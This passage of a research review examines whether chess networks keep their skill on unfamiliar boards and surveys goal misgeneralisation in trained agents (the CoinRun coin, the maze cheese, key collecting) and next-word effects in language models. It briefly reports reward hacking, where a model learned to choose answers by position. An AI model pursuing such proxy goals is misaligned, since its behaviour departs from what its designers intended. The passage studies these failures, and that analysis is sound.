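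Puzzle scores also overstate how well a network plays, because every puzzle contains a tactic to find. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network with a strong incentive to spread its probability over all legal moves. It still solved 83.1% of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles, but it lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original network. The small drop from 70.5% on familiar puzzles to 67.7% on unfamiliar ones is therefore good evidence that the network can still find tactics when there is an extra queen on the board, but much weaker evidence that it could play a whole game from there. On full solutions, which average between three and four moves, its success rate fell from 58.8% on familiar puzzles to 54.7% on unfamiliar ones.

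In the shuffled starting positions, a player has at most 20 legal first moves. Both Stockfish and the network usually advance a pawn two squares or move a knight, which leaves about 12 candidates. Choosing among these at random would match Stockfish's first choice 8% of the time and one of its top ten 83% of the time. The network matches the first choice 22.7% of the time, which is clearly better than chance, but its 88.8% for the top ten is hardly better than chance.

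The network's first moves also vary less than Stockfish's. It advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 Chess960 starting positions, whereas Stockfish did so in 267. If the network had made its moves in the same proportions but without regard to where the pieces stood, it would have matched Stockfish about 12% of the time. It matched more often than that, so it does respond to the arrangement of the pieces, but much of its opening play seems not to depend on it.

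The result for extra pieces is harder to interpret. Of these 1,000 boards, 181 have only one or two legal moves, so a random legal move on those would match Stockfish at least half the time. Those matches would contribute at least 9 of the network's 30.5 percentage points. On other boards, a player with three queens can win with almost any move, so many mismatches probably don't change the outcome of the game. Without a measure of regret, we can't tell which effect is larger.

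On the artificial boards, the network's choices look close to random. By a rough count, a position with three rooks and nine knights has about 65 legal moves, so a random move would match Stockfish's first choice 1.5% of the time and be among its top ten 15% of the time. The network's moves match the first choice 2.0% of the time and are among the top ten 13.8% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues consider this set the one clear failure of what they call strategy adaptation. They are probably right, although White is so far ahead on these boards that many of the mismatched moves may still win.

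The published comparison tests one network on different sets of boards, so differences in regret could come from unfamiliarity, the number of good moves available, or both. A cleaner experiment would train a second network in the same way but without removing any boards, then compare the regret of both networks on the same positions.

### Complete games of Chess960

In complete games, a different move matters only if it affects the result. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in three tournaments, each with five engines, and every pair of players played 100 games. In standard chess and Chess960, the opponents were Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, which weaken the engine by adding noise to its search. The researchers also let the network play on Lichess.

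| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the tournament | 3rd of 6 | 5th of 6 | 6th of 6 |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess games | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Share of Lichess games against humans | 14% | 57% | 76% |

In standard chess, the network's tournament rating was 105 points above the average of the five engines, but in Chess960 it was 132 points below, a drop of almost 240 points relative to the same engines. If the engines also play worse in Chess960, the network's true loss of strength is larger.

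To vary the Chess960 games, the researchers had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides. This drop must therefore come from the network's play in later positions, where the shuffled start has left the pieces and pawns in unusual formations. The pieces, rules and goal are still those of standard chess. The network almost always moved legally, but an observer who expected it to keep its strength because it had been trained on good moves would have been wrong.

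### Horde and the source of the goal

In Horde, a more radical variant, White has 36 pawns and no other pieces, not even a king, while Black has the normal set. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has. The network receives only the position as input, so it has no information about Black's new goal.

The network finished last but won some games. According to the paper's text, it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of its 250 as Black, but the second number appears to be a mistake. In the paper's results table, the engines playing White beat the network in 205 games and there were no draws, which leaves 45 wins for the network as Black. That makes 76 wins in total, which matches its reported score of 15% over 500 games.

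Mészáros and colleagues take the network's better record as Black as a sign that it copes better with a new goal than with 36 pawns. But Black also won 61% of the games between the engines, so Black's side seems to be easier to play. The weakest engine won 40 games as White and 93 as Black, a much larger difference than the network's 31 and 45. The network could therefore have done better as Black without adapting to the new goal. Taking undefended pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, and in Horde the same habit brings Black closer to winning.

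The games as White are more informative because White had the same goal that the network's training labels were based on. The network won only 12% of these games, so the unfamiliar positions were enough to ruin its play even though the goal had not changed.

Stockfish couldn't play in the Horde tournament because it defines winning as checkmate, and in Horde White has no king for Black to checkmate. It had to be replaced with Fairy-Stockfish, a version programmed with the rules and goals of many variants. Search helps a program find moves that lead to a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Stockfish can handle unfamiliar Chess960 positions because checkmate is still the goal and the program can work out new lines from the current position. When the goal changes, someone has to rewrite both the goal and the way the program evaluates positions where it stops searching, since an estimate based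 on attacking the king is useless when there is no king.

A player that searches is easier to redirect than a searchless network. If a programmer changes the definition of winning in its code, the search immediately ranks moves by the new definition. A searchless network has no such definition to edit, so its developers would need to train it further on new labels or new games. The prediction that Stockfish will win therefore depends on the goal in its code matching the goal of the game it is playing.

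### Near-equal ratings on Lichess

On Lichess, the network seemed to do as well in Chess960, where it was rated 1571, as in standard chess, where it was rated 1550. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people rely on remembered openings and patterns much as the network does, so shuffling the starting position handicaps both, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in either game. This explanation may be right, but the ratings are weak evidence for it.

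Lichess rates Chess960 in a separate pool, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable. The network rated above 48.5% of players in standard bullet chess, the fastest common format, and above 42.9% in Chess960. It also played most of its standard games against other programs but most of its Chess960 games against humans, and the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues rated almost 600 points higher against humans than against programs.

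The Chess960 rating also fits poorly with the results it is based on. The network scored 30% against opponents with an average rating of 2041. If every opponent had been rated 2041, that score would correspond to a rating of about 1890, more than 300 points above the rating the network received. A mix of very strong and rather weak opponents could explain the gap, but then many of the games were too one-sided to show much about the network's strength.

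An earlier test by Ruoss and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their 9-million-parameter network had a Lichess blitz rating of 2054, mostly from games against programs, but a Chess960 rating of only 1539, also from games against programs. The two ratings again come from separate pools, but the opponents are more alike than in the later study. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the shift was too large for their networks.

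### Would a stronger network do better?

Mészáros and colleagues' network is about as strong as an average Lichess player, while Monroe and colleagues rate the best searchless networks at around 2400. This is probably partly because it learned only from best moves, which are a weaker training target than move values. It also processed a sixteenth as many training examples as Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. Some of its failures on unfamiliar boards may come from general weakness at chess, which better training would fix.

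A stronger network might do better on unfamiliar positions if it has learned more general facts about chess, or no better if its extra strength comes from knowing familiar kinds of position more thoroughly. Ruoss and colleagues' small network offers some support for the second possibility. In standard chess it was rated about 500 points higher than Mészáros and colleagues' network, but in Chess960 the two ratings were within about 30 points of each other. This comparison is rough, since the networks met different opponents and played standard chess at different speeds. No one seems to have repeated the full set of tests on one of the highest-rated searchless networks.

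### Look-ahead inside the network

Studies of what networks compute internally give another reason to think that some of their skill could carry over to unfamiliar positions. A network that works out where the pieces can go next could do the same on an unfamiliar board, whereas one that only recognises stored patterns should fail where those patterns are missing. Jenner and colleagues, who found that Leela's policy network represents its own later moves, also found parts suited to working out where pieces can go. In 78 of its attention heads, which pass information between squares, information flows along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Another head passes information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by more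 than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a later Leela network evaluates several candidate moves largely in parallel. In the paper's main example, the network takes account of the bishop that supports a checkmate in one, but gives the mate a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%, apparently because it puts too much weight on defence. Cruz found that the use of look-ahead varies greatly from position to position. None of these studies used boards like those of Mészáros and colleagues, so the idea that look-ahead helps on such boards remains a conjecture.

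A network may compute the right move and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, which plays far better than the network of Mészáros and colleagues. The study skips the network's later layers to see which move it would then choose. In many puzzles, a middle layer already ranks the winning move first, but the final layers replace it with another. The study collected 8,648 difficult examples. In 87% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Look-ahead appears to work normally in these positions, since the network represents the later moves of the winning line much as it does in puzzles it solves. Its value output also favours the winning move in 97% of cases.

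The researchers ran Leela's training search on the failed puzzles to see what the policy's training target would have been. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, and the winning move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Someone who predicted the network's play from its objective would therefore have predicted the winning move almost every time, but the network would have played a different move. The positions had most likely never come up in training. If they had, training would have pushed the network towards the solution.

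The study attributes the failures to a preference for safe play, which suits most training positions but loses the win in these. To test this, the researchers altered the network's activity near the end of its computation so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles in the collection. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred simply because puzzles reward aggressive play.

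## Tests outside board games: trained agents and language models

A chess network that fails on an unfamiliar board plays weak moves. Policies trained for other tasks can also fail by keeping their skill in a new situation but using it for something other than what the training reward measured. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An observer who predicts from the training objective will then be wrong about what the policy uses its skill for, as well as how well it performs.

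### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle new levels, which a program can generate in any number. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, which is at the far right of every level.

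In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on such levels and then tested it with the coin in random places. The network chooses its actions from the screen image, without search. It still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

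An agent that ignores the coin will still often pick it up, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it. Counting only coins would have made it look like a mediocre coin collector and missed that it was good at reaching the end of the level.

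The training reward doesn't distinguish "get the coin" from "reach the end", because the character does both at the same moment in every training level. If the designers had rewarded it for reaching the end instead, using the same levels and the same random numbers, every attempt would have earned the same reward and every update would have made the same change to the weights, so training would have produced an identical network. The example of the only red object in sight, from Turner's essay on reward, has the same structure.

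Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin randomly placed in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped further. This is a large effect for a weak incentive. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of the levels where it has moved, as in the 2023 experiment, it loses the reward in only about 0.8% of all training levels.

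### Corners, colours and keys

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese at random spots within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer earned the full reward in training and the objective therefore favoured going to the cheese.

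In a second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location was not a clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent learned the wrong goal if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, but the training reward was the same for both goals.

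In the third environment, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in a corner of the screen.

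Langosco and colleagues suggest that the goal a network learns depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They expect networks to learn proxies, which are goals that correlate with the intended one in training, when the proxies rely on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback. This fits the agents' behaviour with the keys, which they have to pick up before they can earn any reward. But it is a loose guide, and it doesn't obviously explain why agents should favour colour over shape.

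Different parts of a single agent can learn different proxies. Like AlphaZero's network, the CoinRun agent has a value output as well as a policy output. Its value output was high near the end wall and hardly changed when the coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. A policy that headed for the places the value output rated highest would have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. An observer who predicted the agent's behaviour from its value estimates would therefore have been wrong.

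### Telling a different goal from a loss of skill

A policy that scores badly in a new environment may have stopped working, or it may be pursuing the wrong goal. To tell these failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary fixed rule. They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world. For an agent that went to where the goal used to be, the path had a probability of e^−14.1 under the goal explanation and e^−30 under the fixed-rule explanation, so the goal explanation made it about 8 million times as probable. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the fixed-rule explanation fitted slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

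*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) uses a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can describe it as achieving that goal well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the behaviour in a new setting is consistent with an unintended goal but not the intended one, even though a little more training or a better prompt would enable the policy to do the intended task. The definition applies whether or not the network represents a goal internally.

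One of their cases shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. When they replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and received repeated penalties, which it could have avoided by standing still. The agent receives its past rewards as input, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake.

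The recurrent network with two levers responded to its past rewards because its training had included swaps, whereas the sphere agent had trained only with partners worth following.

A policy can also cause the change in situation itself. In *Monster Gridworld*, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so it was right to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. The 25-step episodes contained evidence about the intended goal, since apples earned points and shields never did, but collecting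 too many shields lowered the score very little in so few steps.

In a similar environment with trees to cut down, the agent never stops learning. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to cut them sparingly. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better at it always raised its reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut sparingly. The agent's improvement took it into an unfamiliar situation, whereas Ross and Bagnell's result concerned a policy whose mistakes do so.

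Shah and colleagues produced their language example by prompting an existing model, without further training. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. In every sample, the computer first asks for the values of two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first replied "What's 6?" This is goal misgeneralisation relative to the task the researchers intended. The question is less surprising if Gopher is viewed as a predictor of text, because the computer in every sample dialogue asks something before it answers.

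### When training selects the intended goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) partly answers how small a share of informative levels is enough to correct an agent's goal. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C of the true reward there. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy loses no true reward in all other levels.

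A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average in training. Training usually ends at a policy whose average is only within some ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, training can end at the policy that pursues the proxy, which can lose more than βC in use. With α = 1%, β = 90% and C = 0.8, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.72 in use.

This proves only that goal misgeneralisation is possible, not that training will find the bad policy. In CoinRun, a 2% share was enough to improve the outcome greatly. Which good-enough policy a network learns again depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as its random initial weights.

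Abdel Sadek and colleagues then change the objective. Instead of maximising the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, training should minimise the largest average regret that any mixture could produce:

min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ],

where Λ is a mixture of levels and G is the average regret of policy π on it. The guarantee follows in two steps. The policy sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret anywhere, which means that the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one it meets in use. With the average objective, rare levels hardly count. Here a single kind of level with high regret is enough to rule a policy out.

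In practice, a second program looks for levels on which the current policy has high regret and adds them to training. For example, if the mouse ignores the cheese, the program moves the cheese away from the corner. In experiments with randomly generated grid worlds, training on a fixed mixture led to goal misgeneralisation. Methods that searched for high-regret levels were more robust. They still failed sometimes because they don't always find the policy that the theorem describes.

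The method doesn't require anyone to name the proxy in advance. But the level generator must be able to produce distinguishing levels, and the reward in them must be correct. An example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows why the second condition can be hard to meet. An agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, from labels that are always right. It may learn to report whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only on code that misleads the engineer. Training on such code would require correct labels, which the engineer can't provide unaided.

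The CoinRun result has a simple analogue in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct choice in every multiple-choice training question was A. The reward was accurate for every training question, but the model learned to choose by position. The altered behaviour also carried over to a kind of data the model had not trained on.

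If the reward doesn't determine what an agent will do, regularities in how networks generalise might still make its behaviour predictable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence of such regularities. Agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects were roughly coherent, although nothing in the training objective required this. Agents also tended to favour objects that shared particular features with their training goal. When the goal changed halfway through training, agents kept the values they had learned for the first goal's features, even if those features no longer mattered.

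The order of training also mattered. Suppose an agent learns to collect red balls and then red cubes. Based on the study's findings, its preference for red would grow stronger in the second stage, which would make it harder for the agent to learn to value cubes. If the stages were reversed, it would value balls less. An observer would therefore need to know the order of training, as well as the two objectives, to predict which objects the agent will prefer.

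### Predicting errors from next-word training

Language models are a good test of prediction from the objective because people use them for many tasks other than the one they trained on. A model such as GPT-4 first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of Internet text, and further training then adapts it to follow instructions. In *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" means next-word prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use the training task, the training data and the type of network to predict what errors this first stage should cause. They expect the effects to appear even in tasks where the probability of a sentence should be irrelevant.

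One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. The cipher with a shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. For a given coded text, there is only one right answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer is proportional to the product of two factors:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) · P(answer).

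For an exact decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter how common a sentence is. But a network's estimates are not exact. In one test sentence, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded the verb as "changed". The two words differ by one letter in code, just as they do in English. To use invented figures, suppose the network's estimate of the first factor is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", and the sentence with "changed" is 50 times as common. The products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the wrong answer scores higher. If "changed" had been correct, the same bias toward common sentences would have helped. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a predictor of text should behave as if it calculated these factors separately, not that the network actually does so.

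The predictions held in most of the tests. The low-probability sentences in the table are mostly strings of shuffled words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

| Task given to GPT-4 | What varies | Correct in the likely or common case | Correct in the unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
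| Swap each article with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

When decoding messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet, GPT-4 got at least half right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but less than 3% with every other shift. The same method undoes any shift, but these three are the most common in Internet text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums conventionally use 13. The same pattern appears in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

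The wrong answers are better evidence than the scores, since many theories would predict lower scores on rare tasks. When GPT-4 couldn't decode a message encoded with a shift of 10, it produced "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow. The formula implies this for a model that gets almost no information from the coded text and falls back on what is common. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced a more likely sentence more often than the right answer.

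McCoy and colleagues also predicted that the probability of the input would matter mainly when a model can't work out the answer from general knowledge of the task. Input probability made little or no difference in most tasks, but it had a large effect when models had to give the birthdays of public figures, which a model can get only from its training data.

The 2023 version tested two models. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the same group reported results for five models from four companies, and the main effects mostly held, with some exceptions. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, and the probability of the answer had no significant effect on its acronym results. Gemini 1.0 got none of the ciphers right, so its cipher results could not show an effect. These results don't establish that next-word prediction is the cause. McCoy and colleagues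 acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sentence is, and that any system that learns from examples would do better on common tasks.

### Models that write out their reasoning

GPT-4, as tested here, chooses each word in a single pass, so it works without search in much the same way as a chess network that plays its most probable move. This is less clear for models trained to reason. They also choose each word in a single pass, but they write a long text before answering. In that text, a model can try one shift, reject it because the decoded text makes no sense, and try another. The whole procedure can therefore work like a search, even though no outside program builds a tree of possibilities.

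McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early model of this kind, OpenAI's o1-preview. The company had trained it with rewards for solving reasoning problems, probably after a great deal of next-word prediction. Given both objectives, we would expect it to do better on these puzzles but still be sensitive to probability, and the results matched that prediction. In the cipher task, o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answer was most likely and 47% when it was least likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning for the unlikely answers.

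How common a task was affected o1-preview much less than earlier models. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, perhaps because the tasks had become too easy to show a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of them harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was clearly better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12, but only when the answer was not a very likely sentence.

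Probability could still affect a model that writes out its reasoning, in two ways. The model may drift towards likely text while writing the steps, or it may be more likely to produce reasoning that leads to a plausible answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had models decode words from five bands of probability at all 25 shifts. Step-by-step prompts improved accuracy considerably, but the probability of the answer still affected it. Because o1-preview's reasoning is hidden, outsiders can't check which of the two effects matters more in that model.

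A rival explanation is that language models are bad at unfamiliar tasks. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on newly generated language problems and found they did worse than simple statistical baselines. Novelty could explain the trouble with rare ciphers as well as next-word training does. It is a less convincing explanation for the rot-13 results, where the task stays the same and only the answer changes, and it doesn't explain why the errors lean towards common sentences.

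The o1-preview results are from 2024, and no one seems to have published the same tests on the much stronger models of 2026. If those models solve nearly all of these puzzles, their accuracy can't show whether the effect remains, but the length of their reasoning might. On the acronym task, o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare version, which uses the second letter of each word, but it wrote far more reasoning for the rare version.

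### What the observer needs besides the objective

The next-word objective helped to predict errors in decoding ciphers, although it has nothing to do with ciphers. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but that reward did not predict that the agent would run past it. The difference is mainly in the training data. Internet text contains much information about which sentences are common, and an observer can measure this before running a test. The CoinRun training levels contain no information about what to do when the coin is not where it was in training.

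McCoy and colleagues' prediction was also less specific. They predicted that one kind of example would be harder than another, which can be true on average even if many individual answers go against it. They did not predict GPT-4's accuracy, which can't be calculated from the formula without knowing how noisy the network's estimates are. Predicting what the coin agent will do requires picking one goal from several that fit the training data. Anyone who had noticed in that data that the coin never moved could have warned before the test that the choice was open.

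To go further, the observer needs evidence about inductive bias, which currently comes from experiments on similar networks. An observer who has seen an agent prefer yellow gems to red lines might reasonably expect a similar agent, trained on green stars, to prefer a green ball to a blue star. It is unknown how far such a result applies to other networks or kinds of picture.

The training objective predicts the learned policy better when the candidate policies already behave differently in training. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers with rewards to decide what information to gather before acting. Networks rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like a planner that considers all later steps, while those rewarded for the value of each single step behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. When the researchers gradually gave weight to rewards for later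 steps as well, the networks' behaviour moved from the one-step rule to the planner. A step-by-step reward that was calculated differently but preserved the planner's preferences also produced behaviour like the planner's, so the behaviour depended on which actions the reward favoured rather than on the size of each reward.
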